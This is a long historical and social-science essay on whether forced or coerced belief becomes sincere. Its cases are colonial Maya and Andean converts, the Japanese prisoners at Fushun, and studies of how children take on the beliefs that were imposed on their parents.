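Archaeologists have given a reason to doubt the heap of idols as proof. They dug up several thousand fragments in front of the town hall and analysed 20. Most of the 20 seem to have come from Mayapán, an abandoned city nearby, and two or three probably from northern Belize. Landa may have sent his assistants to collect incense burners from ruins to make the problem look bigger. But the Maya also traded these objects and still left offerings at Mayapán, so we can't tell from the origin of the clay who was using them in 1562.

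Scholars also disagree about the confessions, some of which described human sacrifice, even inside churches. Clendinnen thinks some of these sacrifices took place, the anthropologist Dennis Tedlock gives the evidence less weight, and the historian Richard Greenleaf gives it more. Francisco de Toral, Yucatán's first bishop, arrived that October, stopped the campaign and overturned the sentences. Toral died about ten years later, and Landa came back as bishop and started the campaign again.

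Landa got thousands of confessions by torture, which left everyone else unsure what the Maya had been doing. Some baptized Maya almost certainly prayed to the old gods for rain, but it is less clear what this shows about their Christianity, because the accused included choirmasters and sacristans. *Church in Colonial Middle America* says that Landa had mistaken docility for assent, which would make these men conformists. But in a passage that Waggish quotes, Clendinnen suggests that the Maya scholars who had talked with Landa about their religion probably took him for a fellow expert and could have had no notion of a faith that excluded all others. A choirmaster who sang at Mass and burned incense in a cave may have been sincere in both.

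### The dancing sickness

Some people in Peru did insist on a choice. In the 1560s, thirty years after the Spaniards conquered the Inca empire, preachers around Huamanga (now Ayacucho) announced that the *huacas*, gods who lived in mountains, springs and stones, were coming back. Christians had burned or overthrown many of them. According to the sources described in *The Taki Onqoy and the Andean Nation* (Mumford, 1998), the preachers said that God had beaten the *huacas* when Pizarro arrived, but that God's turn was over and the sea would rise and drown the Spaniards. The *huacas* no longer spoke from stones but entered people, who trembled and rolled on the ground. Followers were to give up Spanish food and clothes, stay out of the churches and drop their Christian names. The movement was called Taki Onqoy, usually translated as "disease of the dance."

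Two witnesses recalled that some of the women called themselves Santa María and Santa María Magdalena so that people would revere them as saints. Although the rebellion sounds like a population throwing off a religion it had never believed, even people rebelling against the Christian God seem to have thought his saints had power they could use.

Nearly everything known about Taki Onqoy comes from documents that two priests in Cuzco produced. One of them, Cristóbal de Albornoz, claimed in petitions for promotion to have uncovered 8,000 followers. According to Mumford, the historian Pedro Guibovich found that Albornoz had originally gone to the area to investigate unpaid tithes, and argued that the movement was much smaller than Albornoz claimed. Gabriela Ramos pointed out that Albornoz's first petition, in 1569, doesn't mention the movement, and she saw no reason to believe it had existed.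 But *Mesianism in Hispanic America* (2007) reports that the priest Bartolomé Álvarez, in a separate source, described a ritual of the same name in Oruro, in what is now Bolivia. Albornoz therefore probably didn't make up the name, but his figure of 8,000 followers may well be false.

The French historian Pierre Duviols, who published one of Albornoz's manuscripts, more or less accepted its account. He saw Taki Onqoy as a religious reconquest by the last Incas, who were holding out in the forest at Vilcabamba. No surviving document from Vilcabamba mentions it.

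### When the visitor came

From about 1610 the archbishops of Lima ran campaigns to "extirpate," or root out, idolatry. The Inquisition had no authority over Indians, so the archbishops sent their own judges, called visitors. In 1621 the Jesuit De Arriaga wrote the visitors' manual, *The Extirpation of Idolatry in Peru*. Jacinto Pazos notes in a review of a recent edition that the manual includes the edict visitors published against idolatry and the rules they left in each town.

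A visitor arrived with a notary and usually some Jesuits, who preached every day. The visitor read out the edict and gave people a few days to denounce themselves or their neighbours. He questioned likely informants in private, using promises and threats, and wrote down each *huaca* and who looked after it. Villagers then brought in their sacred objects, and he burned those that were flammable. He had the ritual specialists whipped and their hair cut off, put up crosses where the *huacas* had stood, and moved on.

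De Arriaga reported that one set of visits between February 1617 and July 1618 turned up 603 major *huacas*, 3,418 small household figures and 617 mummies of ancestors. Families had also taken 477 bodies out of the churches and moved them to the ancestors' caves. They said they did this out of love, because the dead suffered in the churches with the earth pressing down on them.

The visitors were still finding such things in 1656–57, more than 120 years after the conquest. In *Cristianización y religiosidad en el Perú Colonial*, Hampe Martínez describes an investigation in those years at San Pedro de Hacas, north of Lima. Scotus had expected the descendants of forced converts to believe freely after three or four generations, about as long as had passed at Hacas. The village had native religious teachers who held festivals with offerings and fasts, and who kept a separate moral code that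 distinguished offences against Andean custom from the sins in the catechism.

Duviols treated the campaigns as a fight against native religions that were still alive and distinct. Kenneth Mills, using the Hacas records that Duviols had edited, thinks instead that the teachers who rejected Christianity were a small minority. Most villagers moved between the two religions, and many were active Catholics who also kept up Andean practices, which were changing too. On his account, both the teachers and the priests opposed this mixing because they wanted people to choose one religion. According to the National Humanities Center's *Idolatry and Its Enemies*, which describes Mills's 1997 book, many of the baptized Andeans under suspicion considered themselves Christians, and churchmen disagreed about what to do with them.

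Nicholas Griffiths (1998), in *La Cruz y la Serpiente*, puts more weight on resistance. As Hampe Martínez summarises him, Andeans "domesticated" Christianity by fitting it into a native framework, and many of the people whom the visitors punished went straight back to their old practices. Griffiths also shows that villagers used the trials for their own ends, accusing headmen they wanted to get rid of and bringing countercharges to discredit the judges. This makes the records hard to use, because an accusation of idolatry may reflect hostility towards a headman more than his religious practice.

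### Toads and knotted cords

In *El simio de dios*, Juan Carlos Estenssoro (2001) says all these historians have trusted the visitors too much. He argues that much of what the Church condemned as ancient idolatry was Catholic practice the Church itself had taught.

Confession is his best example. In 1585 the bishops of Peru published official sermons in Spanish, Quechua and Aymara. One told Andeans that each sin they confessed left through the mouth as a demon or an ugly toad, and that if they held one back, all the others would return. An engraving from about the same time shows spiders, snakes and toads crawling out of a kneeling man. The warning worked. On one Jesuit mission in 1617, about 2,000 people confessed, and the priests counted more than 5,000 return visits from penitents afraid that a toad was still inside them.

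The same sermon told people to prepare by making a *quipu*, the knotted cords on which Andeans kept accounts, and recording their sins on it as they would a debt. In 1631 Juan Pérez Bocanegra, a parish priest near Cuzco, reported with alarm that Andean men and women were teaching others to confess with coloured cords. He wanted the cords burned in front of their owners, yet he admitted that those who used them took communion more worthily than those who didn't. In 1649 the archbishop of Lima had the old sermons reprinted, but the reprint left out the one that ordered the cords. By then, inspectors were treating *quipus* as a sign of idolatry.

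The Church also reversed its policy on ceremonies. Before 1582 many missionaries told converts to honour God with the ceremonies they had once used for idols. In the next century the Church destroyed or banned the costumes and ornaments left over, as if they had always been pagan. An inspector could have found items that a friar had ordered fifty years earlier.

Estenssoro also offers a motive for the reversals. "Indian" was a legal status that brought tribute, forced labour and exclusion from the priesthood. Spain justified its rule by the need to convert the Indians, so a Church that declared them converted would have undermined both that status and Spanish rule. This motive is plausible, but harder to show than the reversals themselves, since churchmen never stated it. They blamed the devil, the "ape of God," for rites that looked too Catholic. They had a long tradition to draw on. Lara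 Cisneros explains in *La idolatría de los indios americanos* that the Church had been classing other people's worship as superstition since Augustine's time. Estenssoro notes that the authorities rarely held trials or ordered whippings over these near-Catholic rites, and he takes this as a sign that they knew the difference between such rites and idolatry.

His other cases are less clearly Christian. Near Potosí in 1637, worshippers cut a slice of hallucinogenic cactus in the shape of a communion wafer, surrounded it with flowers, said that Santiago, the apostle James, was hidden inside, and then drank the cactus. Near Cuzco a couple of years later, native priests said that maize cakes and maize beer turned into their own god, just as bread and wine turned into the Spaniards' god. Both groups understood the doctrine of the Mass very well, but the second used it to worship a rival god. Keeping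 an ancestor's mummy in a cave had no basis in the 1585 sermons.

### Sincere about what?

Around 1580 the Dominican friar Diego Durán scolded a Nahua man for spending all his savings on a wedding. The man told him not to be alarmed, because his people were still *nepantla*, "in the middle." When Durán pressed him, he explained that they weren't yet firmly rooted in the faith. They believed in God and also kept their old customs. Durán thought this a terrible excuse, but the man had no obvious reason to invent it.

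Asking whether a Nahua penitent was sincere or pretending is of limited use, because we can judge his sincerity only once we know what he meant. If *tlatlacolli* meant damage to him and sin to the friar, he could believe his own confession without believing what the friar heard. The friars' creed also denied all other gods. Someone could believe everything it affirmed, including that God made the world, that Christ rose, and that baptism saves, without ever taking in that denial. He could keep up his rites for rain and consider himself a Christian, while the friar considered him an idolater. *¡Que siempre haya gloria!* (2024) uses the plural "convert Christianities," which seems about right.

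Some people may still have been pretending. Someone who was should have dropped Catholic practice once the priest left, while someone who had remade the faith should have continued it, perhaps in a form the priest disliked. Peru and Mexico never had a moment like 1781 in Bohemia, because both kept Catholicism as the only legal religion when they became independent in the 1820s. But many villages went without a priest for long periods. The Jesuits describe Andeans who waited anxiously for a confessor, or who sent someone else to confess for them when they couldn't reach one. In 1615 the authorities near Lima complained that Indians were saying Mass and hearing confessions without permission. Nobody forced the Indians to do this, and they risked punishment for it.

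Hiding a religious practice shows at least that a family knew the priest forbade it, since a family that saw no conflict between honoring its ancestors and honoring the saints would have had no reason of its own to hide either. It doesn't show that the family rejected the rest of the priest's religion. Wills in Nahuatl and other documents that people wrote for each other rather than for a judge would be better evidence, especially wills in which someone left money for Masses that no one required.

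Evidence like this suggests that the same person could sincerely adopt one Christian practice and only comply with another. People made confession their own, but many never accepted burial in the church. A man who carried his father's body out at night had only been complying at the funeral, but he may still have taken confession seriously, knotting cords to record his sins and worrying about leaving any out.

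## Was the repentance of Japanese prisoners at Fushun real?

Chinese officials wanted the Japanese prisoners held at Fushun, in north-east China, to confess to murder, torture and rape during the war. Many of the men had committed these crimes. Unlike the Nahuas and Andeans who confessed to friars, they didn't have to learn a foreign idea of sin before their confessions could mean what their listeners wanted. When the prisoners arrived in 1950, nearly all of them denied being criminals. Within six years, some were asking for the death penalty.

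The Soviet army captured about 600,000 Japanese in 1945. King and Muminov, in *Japan Still Has Cadres Remaining*, find that the Soviets treated their Japanese prisoners with more neglect and mistrust than the Chinese Communists did, and used them for mass labour. In July 1950 Soviet officials handed 969 of these prisoners to China's new Communist government as suspected war criminals. They included soldiers of all ranks, from privates to generals, and police and officials from Manchukuo, the puppet state Japan had set up in north-east China. China held about 140 others at Taiyuan, who had fought on the Nationalist side in the civil war after Japan's surrender.

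### White rice and a question

Tsubota (2006), in *How the Japanese War Criminals Recognized Their Sin for the War Crimes*, quotes a sergeant named Ebato on the journey to Fushun. He spent the Soviet part locked in a stifling cattle wagon, with dry bread he couldn't eat because he had no water. At the border he got a seat in a Chinese passenger coach and a lunch of steamed buns, roast pork and boiled eggs. He wept, and later said this was what first began to change his mind.

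Then the prisoners saw the words "war criminals" on the prison rules. *A Study of Making the New Relationships between War Criminals and Sufferers* (Tsubota, 2019) describes how they reacted. Tominaga, a lieutenant, thought war criminals were emperors, ministers and generals, and that it was ridiculous to use the term for small fry like him. Fujita Shigeru, who had commanded a division, shouted that he was not a war criminal either. Yamaoka, an intelligence NCO, refused to eat until the director would see him, and argued that if he was a war criminal, so were all 20,000 men in his division. The director told him to start by thinking about what he himself had done in the war, and why.

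Zhou Enlai, China's premier, had ordered the staff not to hit or insult the prisoners, and to let nobody die or escape. The prisoners did no forced labour. They ate white rice while the staff ate coarse grain, and they had doctors, a large bath, sports and plays. Many of the staff hated this. One, Yu Ruihua, had lost a one-year-old daughter to Japanese soldiers and couldn't understand why the prisoners ate better than their guards. Another, Jin Yuan, asked to fight in Korea instead, but stayed and later became the director.

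Zhou also had diplomatic reasons for treating the prisoners well. *War Criminals and the Road to Sino-Japanese Normalization* (Cathcart and Nash, 2009) uses Chinese foreign ministry files to show that by the mid-1950s he wanted to restore relations with Japan and draw it away from the United States. He told colleagues in March 1956 that lenient treatment could win over even Japanese veterans. His motives don't show whether the prisoners were sincere, but they mean his officials needed the repentance to look convincing.

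### How Sawada's confession changed

The prisoners studied in groups, reading Lenin on imperialism and a history of Japanese capitalism, and later international law. In 1954 the government sent 366 officials to investigate their crimes. According to Chinese accounts that Cathcart and Nash cite, the team collected testimony from nearly 27,000 witnesses in two years. Each prisoner had to write down what he had done, including dates, places, the number of houses burned and how he had killed people. Men from the same unit checked each other's accounts. The investigators told them neither to exaggerate nor to play anything down. They usually withheld their evidence to see whether a man would confess without it, and confronted those who kept lying.

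In *Creating a Theater of Law in Mao's China*, the historian Barak Kushner describes the prison's own 1964 review of the process. The reviewers thought the prisoners resisted for the first year, then softened as they saw how the staff treated them and how well China did in the Korean War. By autumn 1954, according to the review, the prisoners admitted that Japan had been the aggressor but still struggled to see their own acts as crimes. They fully accepted their guilt only around the summer of 1956, just as the trials began. The staff had good reason to report success by the time of the trials, so the last date is a little suspicious.

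A second lieutenant named Sawada found it unusually hard to confess because he had never been in combat. In Siberia he had signed a false statement that he had bayoneted a prisoner, hoping it would get him home sooner. The Soviets used it as grounds for sending him to China. At Fushun he admitted only that he had stood and watched, to toughen himself, while two other officer candidates bayoneted a bound Chinese prisoner. He said he was ashamed and would accept any punishment. His fellow prisoners and the Chinese investigators rejected the confession.

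Sawada then listened to ordinary soldiers confess. They wept and shouted, and some threw themselves on the floor and begged for punishment. He began to think about the dead man's family, and about why nobody had been able to save him. His revised confession, which Tsubota says was only one line longer, added that he had helped surround the man so that he couldn't escape, and had let his comrades stab him.

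He may have been learning what his judges wanted to hear, or realizing that he had been more than a spectator. He was clearly under pressure, since they had already turned him down once. But he still didn't say that he had used the bayonet himself, although he had signed a statement saying exactly that in Siberia. He could easily have added it if he had only wanted to satisfy the investigators.

The pressure was too much for some prisoners. One threw himself into the latrine pit, and a member of staff jumped in after him and gave him artificial respiration, but the prisoner later died. Another killed himself by drinking disinfectant. Fushun was mild compared with Siberia, or with the chains and sleepless nights that Lifton's subjects described, but the men still did not know when they would go home or whether they would live.

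### Fujita and the witness

General Fujita later described how he changed. After one year he still told the director that he had done nothing wrong in China. In his second year, he began to find it odd to remember himself walking about with a sabre and medals. In his third, he noticed that nobody had ever shouted at him, while he had ordered his own prisoners killed. The staff also nursed him through a stomach ulcer, but he still couldn't say aloud that he had been wrong.

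Then Fujita learned about the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and the violence of American soldiers in occupied Japan. In August 1954 he wrote that "American imperialism" filled him with hatred, and that the families of the ten thousand people he had killed must feel the same about him. The wording is close to the political line the prisoners were studying. In a 1955 report, the prison boasted that they now understood that capitalists had caused the war and that American imperialism controlled Japan. But comparing his hatred to that of his victims' families demanded much more of Fujita than repeating a slogan would.

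China put 45 of the prisoners on trial in June and July 1956. *Creating a Theater of Law in Mao's China* describes how carefully officials planned the trials. In Shenyang they used a cinema fitted with stage lighting and film cameras, and they wanted to know the outcome in advance. The defendants had already confessed, and officials in Beijing vetted the news reports. Under these conditions, a defendant's tears in court are weak evidence that his repentance was real.

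Twenty-six witnesses testified against Fujita. One was Zhang Putao, aged 62, the only member of her family to survive an attack by his regiment, which had killed 140 villagers and thrown their bodies down a well. Fujita remembered that she tried to climb over the table to get at him, and that he wished she would kick or bite him. When the court sentenced him to 18 years, he said that the witnesses wanted him dead and would not be satisfied.

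Nobody received a death or life sentence. The Nationalists had sentenced 149 of 883 Japanese defendants to death a few years earlier, according to figures Tsubota gives. The 45 got between eight and 20 years, and the court counted toward their sentences the 11 years the Fushun men had already spent in Soviet and Chinese custody. The government released the remaining prisoners, about a thousand, without charge that summer. The last of the 45 went home in 1964.

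### Back in Japan

In September 1957 some of the men founded the Association of Returnees from China, or Chukiren. It helped members who had money troubles, and campaigned against militarism and for friendship with China. Its first book, in which members described their own war crimes, sold 50,000 copies in three weeks. Members went on testifying for decades and helped pay for memorials in China. They disbanded the association in 2002 because they had grown too old, and younger supporters set up a successor.

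It is unclear how many of the roughly 1,000 men joined the association, which started with thirty members. Kushner writes that the returnees took up the cause "almost to a man," and Tsubota says that every one of them changed, but neither gives a count of those who stayed away. Tsubota relies heavily on men who wrote for the association's magazine or agreed to talk to her. A man who signed a confession at Fushun, went home and never mentioned it again would hardly appear in such sources. Silence doesn't prove that he was insincere, though. A corporal named Kaneko didn't begin testifying in public until about 1996, when he was 76.

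Speaking out could make the men's lives harder. Newspapers called them brainwashed, employers turned them away, and the police followed them. Many Japanese already distrusted anyone who had been in communist hands. *From imperial revenants to Cold War victims* describes the same distrust of soldiers who had returned from Soviet camps a few years before. Other veterans were angry at the men for embarrassing the army. Members of the association did gain friends, some financial help and warm welcomes in China, but a man who wanted an easy life would have kept quiet. Their speaking out is much better evidence of sincerity than anything they said in prison.

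### Were the confessions true?

Some of the confessions match other evidence. Major General Uesaka Masaru confessed to ordering the use of poison gas in tunnels under the village of Beituan in 1942. Kushner thinks the wording probably wasn't his own, because the same phrases turn up in many confessions. But one of the battalion commanders, Major Ōe, had written that his men used poison gas to "annihilate" the enemy, in a report kept in Japan's defence archives. In the 1990s Ōe told a journalist that it had only been sneezing gas. Japan's official history of the fighting doesn't mention gas, and its editor eventually admitted that he had followed instructions to leave it out.

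Other confessions are less reliable. The Japanese writer Tanabe Toshio, who rejects what he calls a masochistic view of his country's history, compared the confession of another general, Suzuki Hiraku, with the general's diary. Suzuki confessed to killing prisoners with poison gas, but according to Tanabe the diary mentions only smoke and tear gas. Suzuki also confessed to spreading plague. Even Fujiwara Akira, a historian who thought the confessions showed the trials to be fair, believed Suzuki had probably put this together from other prisoners' stories. Kushner considers Tanabe selective because Tanabe always prefers the less damning version, but he takes some of Tanabe's doubts seriously.

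Suzuki's plague story shows that a prison can produce false confessions even when it tells inmates not to exaggerate. Still, such mistakes don't cast much doubt on the men's general admission that they had killed civilians and prisoners, because there was plenty of other evidence for it.

### Why did they change?

The conservative historian Hata Ikuhiko said that the prisoners' conversion or "brainwashing" remained a mystery. In *Afterlives of the Damned*, Kushner reports asking Hou Jiahua, a former director of the Fushun site, about it. She replied by asking why the men would have come back year after year to thank their jailers if anyone had forced them. Kushner objects that holding people for years before trial is itself strong pressure to change. The visits suggest that the change lasted, but they don't show that it began without coercion.

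In *The Real Manchurian Candidates*, Kushner (2022) adds that nobody clearly defined "reform," so China's leaders could decide for themselves who had achieved it. Locke had made much the same complaint about Proast's magistrate. Kushner also compares Fushun with *tenkō*, the practice by which Japan in the 1930s let leftists avoid prison if they renounced their views. He rejects the Cold War fear that the returnees were sleeper agents, because they did not try to undermine the Japanese state.

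Gratitude clearly mattered, but gratitude for the light sentences can't explain confessions that the men wrote in 1954, before they were sentenced. Fujita expected a death sentence right up to the verdict, though others may have guessed that they would live, since the prison had executed nobody in their four years there. The good treatment came earlier and probably had more influence. Tsuchiya, a former military policeman, said that he had thought of the Chinese as insects and had never let his own prisoners wash. At Fushun, people whose families the Japanese had killed looked after him when he was ill. Their kindness didn't prove that the war was wrong, but it was quite good evidence against his view of the Chinese.

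Loyalty to the group helps explain both how the men changed and why the change lasted. Sawada's comrades moved him more than his captors did. Back home, the Fushun men supported each other through the association, and Schein thought a new attitude needed this kind of support to last. Group loyalty less easily explains why they kept confessing to strangers who despised them for it.

The best explanation for the part of the change that lasted is probably that the men recognized what they had done. The missionaries Lifton studied went home and found that almost everyone thought it absurd to call them spies, whereas a Japanese veteran still remembered the people he had killed. He didn't need the prison or the Communist Party to keep reminding him of those killings, although he might never have faced them without that pressure.

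This explanation works less well for the politics that came with the confessions. Koyama Ichiro told a prison meeting that if he and his comrades were executed, they would shout "Long live the People's Republic of China" instead of hailing the emperor. Cathcart and Nash say that the returnees were among Beijing's best apologists for the rest of the Cold War. If the returnees had acted only from horror at the killing of civilians, they would presumably have condemned the violence of Mao's Cultural Revolution too, but Cathcart and Nash's description suggests that few did so in public. Their support for the Chinese government looks more like what Kelman called identification, which rests on a relationship. The same man could have repented of a massacre and still been loyal to the people who had made him repent.

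Fushun is therefore an unusual case of coerced belief. The men changed as adults and within six years, while in Saxony and Bohemia the clearest signs of commitment came from later generations. But much of what their captors wanted them to believe was true, and the captors were fairly gentle. We can't tell from these men whether the same methods would have made them believe something false.

Chinese Nationalists later held at the prison might have helped to answer that. The Communists called them war criminals too, in many cases for little more than having fought on the losing side. When the government released the last 293 of them in 1975, it let them live wherever they liked, and Kushner reports that only ten chose Taiwan, where the Nationalists still ruled. But some had been in prison for 26 years, and a man might have stayed in China because his family was there, whatever he thought of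 the Communists.

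## When do children come to believe what was imposed on their parents?

The prisoners at Fushun were adults who could remember what they used to believe, unlike most of the sincere Catholics in eighteenth-century Bohemia or most of the Saxons who endowed churches two generations after Widukind's baptism. Economists have modelled how children come to hold beliefs that were imposed on their parents, and have measured the effect of schools in a few places where a government suddenly changed the curriculum.

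### Whom the child copies

The standard model comes from Bisin and Verdier (2001), in *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*. Each family has one parent and one child, and there are two possible traits, which here can be an old faith and a new one. The child takes on the parent's faith with probability d. Otherwise the child copies someone picked at random from the whole population. If q is the share of people who hold the old faith, a child of old-faith parents ends up with it with probability

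d + (1 − d) × q

The second part of the formula covers children who don't learn the faith at home but pick it up from a teacher or neighbour. If d is 0.5 and 90 percent of people hold the old faith, 95 percent of their children will hold it too. So will 45 percent of the children of new-faith parents, which keeps the total at 90 percent. The shares never change if both sides are equally good at teaching their children, but if one side is better at it and each side's d stays fixed, that side slowly takes over.

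If the ruler punishes the old faith and everyone who holds it hides it outside the home, a child looking there for someone to copy sees only people who profess the new one. The old faith's visible share is zero, even though its real share is still 90 percent. The second part of the formula therefore becomes zero, and the old faith keeps only the fraction d of its followers in each generation.

| Generation | Share holding the old faith if people practise it openly | Share if they hide it outside the home |
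|---|---|---|
| Adults at the time of the decree | 90% | 90% |
| Their children | 90% | 45% |
| Their grandchildren | 90% | 22.5% |
| Their great-grandchildren | 90% | 11.25% |

The parents in the right-hand column are exactly as good at teaching their children as those in the middle column. The old faith declines there only because parents no longer get any help from their neighbours.

### What the illustration leaves out

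In the illustration, d stays the same however small the group becomes. Bisin and Verdier's main point was that it shouldn't. Parents who belong to a majority can leave much of the work to society, while parents in a minority have to try harder. When parents choose their own effort in this way, Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, show that both traits survive. In the simplest version, the long-run share of the old faith is

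V₁ / (V₁ + V₂)

where V₁ is how much old-faith parents would mind having a new-faith child, and V₂ is how much new-faith parents would mind the reverse. If old-faith parents mind three times as much, their share settles at 75 percent, even if it starts at 1 percent.

Forced conversion can succeed in this model even though minority parents try harder to pass on their faith. They try harder only because their neighbours help less, and when everyone hides the old faith, the neighbours give no help from the start. Parents therefore make their greatest effort in the first generation and have no reason to increase it later. Unless they succeed with every child, the share of people who hold the old faith keeps falling by the same proportion each generation.

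But concealment is rarely that complete. Suppose 80 percent of the people a child from an old-faith family knows well also hold the faith in secret, and let the child know it. The child's chance of keeping the faith rises from 50 to 90 percent, and after three generations about two-thirds of the population still hold it. This may partly explain why secret Protestantism lasted in valleys where neighbours knew of each other's faith.

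The model also gives each child only one parent, so it leaves out mixed marriages, and it includes no preachers from abroad. It treats a faith as something people either have or lack, which fits colonial Mexico badly. It also leaves out the age at which parents tell their children about their own faith. Careful parents may wait until a child is twelve, and by then the child may believe the catechism.

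### Missing arguments

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran gave another reason why hiding a belief can destroy it. He called misrepresenting what one wants or thinks because of social pressure "preference falsification". Nobody has time to work out every question alone, so people rely on what others say in public. Critics of a creed who keep quiet protect themselves, but they also withhold the facts and arguments that other people would need to become critics. Kuran thought that an opinion people dare not express in public could become one that hardly anyone thinks of.

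This would affect d as well as the visible share. A father who has never heard anyone defend the old faith can tell his daughter that the priest is wrong, but not why. Each generation has fewer answers, so the fraction that keeps the faith might shrink over time.

Kuran also used preference falsification to explain the sudden collapse of Communist rule in eastern Europe in 1989. Many people had been hiding their dislike of it, and when a few dared to show theirs, others followed. So silence can make a creed look much stronger than it is for a while, and later make it really strong. Whether it does probably depends on how many people still remember the alternative. The argument is plausible, but it is harder to test than the effects of schooling, because there is no record of thoughts that people never had.

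### Three changes in what schools taught

Until the 1970s nearly every West German state made religious education compulsory. A pupil who finished the highest school grade had received about 1,000 hours of it, compared with 240 hours of physics. The churches approved the teachers, and the lessons taught the doctrine of one denomination. Between 1972 and 2004, eight of the eleven states let pupils take a non-religious ethics course instead.

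*Can Schools Change Religious Attitudes?* (Arold, Woessmann and Zierow, 2024) used the states' different reform dates to measure the effect of the compulsory lessons. It combined three surveys with up to 58,000 adults, and compared people who started school before and after their state's reform with people of the same ages in other states. Those who started after the reform were less religious as adults, by 7 percent of a standard deviation. The share who called themselves religious fell by 2.9 percentage points, against an average of 52.4 percent. Those who started after the reform also went to church less and were less likely to be church members. Membership is a fairly good sign of commitment in Germany because members pay a tax, which in one example came to €449 a year on a salary of €37,000.

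The effect is small, but so was the reform, since only about a fifth of pupils now take ethics or a similar subject, and far fewer did at first. The reform also changed religious lessons, which had to compete with the new subject. Bavaria's 1967 Catholic curriculum never mentioned non-Christian religions, while the 1979 curriculum spent part of a year on them.

Chance could also explain some of the result, because there were only eleven states. Arold and colleagues randomly shuffled the reform dates among the states 1,000 times, and one shuffle in ten produced a drop of at least 6.7 percent of a standard deviation, close to the actual 7.1. But they found a larger drop of 16 percent when they compared neighbouring counties on either side of a state border. Compulsory lessons probably made some pupils more religious for life. Most of the effect was in Catholic areas, where religion already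 mattered more.

China's government changed its high-school politics textbooks between 2004 and 2010, with the stated aim of shaping pupils' views. Provinces switched in different years, and students who started high school one year apart could study entirely different books. *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 Peking University students who had started high school between 2006 and 2009. Those who had used the new books were closer to the views the government wanted: they trusted officials more, thought China more democratic, and were more sceptical of free markets and of democracy without limits.

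The students may have been giving official answers they didn't believe, since students at a top university are very good at this and they still lived under the government whose textbooks they had studied. But if they had only been reciting, their answers should have shifted toward the new textbooks on every subject. Their sense of national identity barely changed, and they became less keen on protecting the environment, although the new books were meant to make them keener. They had also put less money into stocks and bonds, which fits their new doubts about markets. The study compares two versions of official doctrine, so it can't show how much the students would have differed if they had never studied either.

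Neither study can show what happens to a belief when the regime that taught it has fallen and the belief has become shameful. The best evidence on this comes from Germans who grew up under the Nazis. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) uses surveys from 1996 and 2006 that asked people in 264 towns and cities about Jews. It counts people as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions, including whether Jews were partly responsible for their own persecution.

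People born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet this definition than people born in other decades, of whom 3.6 percent met it. They were between 6 and 15 when the war ended, and more than half a century later some of them still believed what they had learned. Older Germans are more anti-Semitic in general, but when Voigtländer and Voth looked only at people born before 1950, the difference was still 3.9 points.

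Children everywhere in Germany had Nazi schooling, so the comparison is between age groups, and people born in the 1930s also lived through bombing, hunger and defeat as children. But the effect was larger in places where openly anti-Semitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912, long before Hitler. War and hunger alone wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, which makes Nazi schooling a more convincing explanation.

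The number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members in a town made no measurable difference. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that schools and youth organizations were probably the main influence. That may be right, but they couldn't test it by comparing towns, because schooling was the same everywhere. They quote a former member of the Hitler Youth who said that children like him never had a chance unless their parents were brave enough to resist, and that few were.

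### When a ban strengthens what it bans

German-American parents did resist. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, German immigrants and their children were one of the country's largest and best-assimilated minorities, and many sent their children to schools that taught in German. In 1919 Indiana and Ohio banned German from elementary schools, including private and church schools, while neighbouring Michigan and Kentucky did not.

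In *Backlash*, Fouka (2016) traced about 14,600 sons of German immigrants who lived on either side of these state borders to later censuses. She compared those young enough to have been at school under the ban with those who were too old. The younger men in Indiana and Ohio, whom the ban was meant to make more American, were 7 to 9 percentage points more likely than the younger men across the border to marry another German-American. They also gave their children more German names, a difference about as large as that between Ted and Adelbert. Using army records, Fouka also found that men exposed to the ban were 7 percentage points less likely to volunteer in the Second World War. Only about 13 percent of men their age volunteered at all.

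Bisin and Verdier's model can explain this if parents made up for what the schools had stopped doing. The backlash was stronger in counties with fewer Germans, where parents could rely less on neighbours, and in counties with more Lutherans, whose churches cared most about schooling in German. It was weaker or reversed among children with only one German parent. A later presentation, *Language policies in education and the possibility of identity backlash* (Fouka, 2023), adds figures on Sunday-school attendance and church services in German as direct evidence that parents and churches compensated for the change in schooling.

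Some of these results are fragile. The ban seems to have made marriage to outsiders more common until Fouka accounts for how many Germans were available to marry. The estimate that the ban cut volunteering by roughly a third or more also deserves some suspicion, because it rests on a handful of states. Other researchers studied English-only school laws and immigrant children in general. According to the economics society SIOE, they found that the laws had very little effect on average, and that these children were no more or less likely to serve in the army in the Second World War. Both findings can be true, since a reaction among families with two German parents could disappear in an average over all immigrants. But it would be wrong to assume that bans usually backfire.

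The other cases Fouka lists had mixed results. She counts nineteenth-century France and twentieth-century Catalonia as places where schools changed people's identity, but says that secularizing schools in Turkey and Germanizing them in Prussia provoked backlashes. Arold and colleagues mention another backlash in Indonesia, where Islamic schools reacted against mass secular education in the 1970s and people became more religious.

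These studies mostly measure identity, and a person can feel more German without believing anything new. A language ban also requires less of people than a forced conversion does. Still, parents who work this hard to preserve a language would presumably work at least as hard to preserve a religion they thought their children needed for salvation.

### Certain and uncertain restrictions

Backlash can also come from reactance, which doesn't depend on parents. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people who believe they are free to do something are motivated to win that freedom back when someone threatens it. But other research found that people often talk themselves into liking restrictions they have to live with.

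Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, suspected that people either resist a restriction or rationalize it, depending on whether it is certain. In one of their two studies, participants read that lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Some also read that the government had decided to lower them and that the change would definitely happen. Others read that it would probably happen but that officials might still vote it down. Compared with people who read nothing about a decision, those told the change was certain supported it more, and those told it might fail supported it less.

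In the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, Laurin explains that if she can't do anything about a restriction, "I'm better off if I just give up." But if she has a chance of beating it, she says, wanting the forbidden thing more gives her the energy to fight.

Two studies are limited evidence, and reading about a speed limit is very different from losing a church, but the idea fits some of the history. The Supreme Court struck down laws like Ohio's in 1923, after only four years, while the Habsburgs kept up their pressure for about 160 years. Fouka also concludes that a policy is more likely to succeed when it is strictly enforced, makes demands that people can meet, and offers real benefits to those who join the majority. But people can refuse to accept a restriction even when it is certain to continue. Prussia had ruled its Polish subjects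 for most of a century when it stepped up the Germanization of their schools, and this still provoked them.

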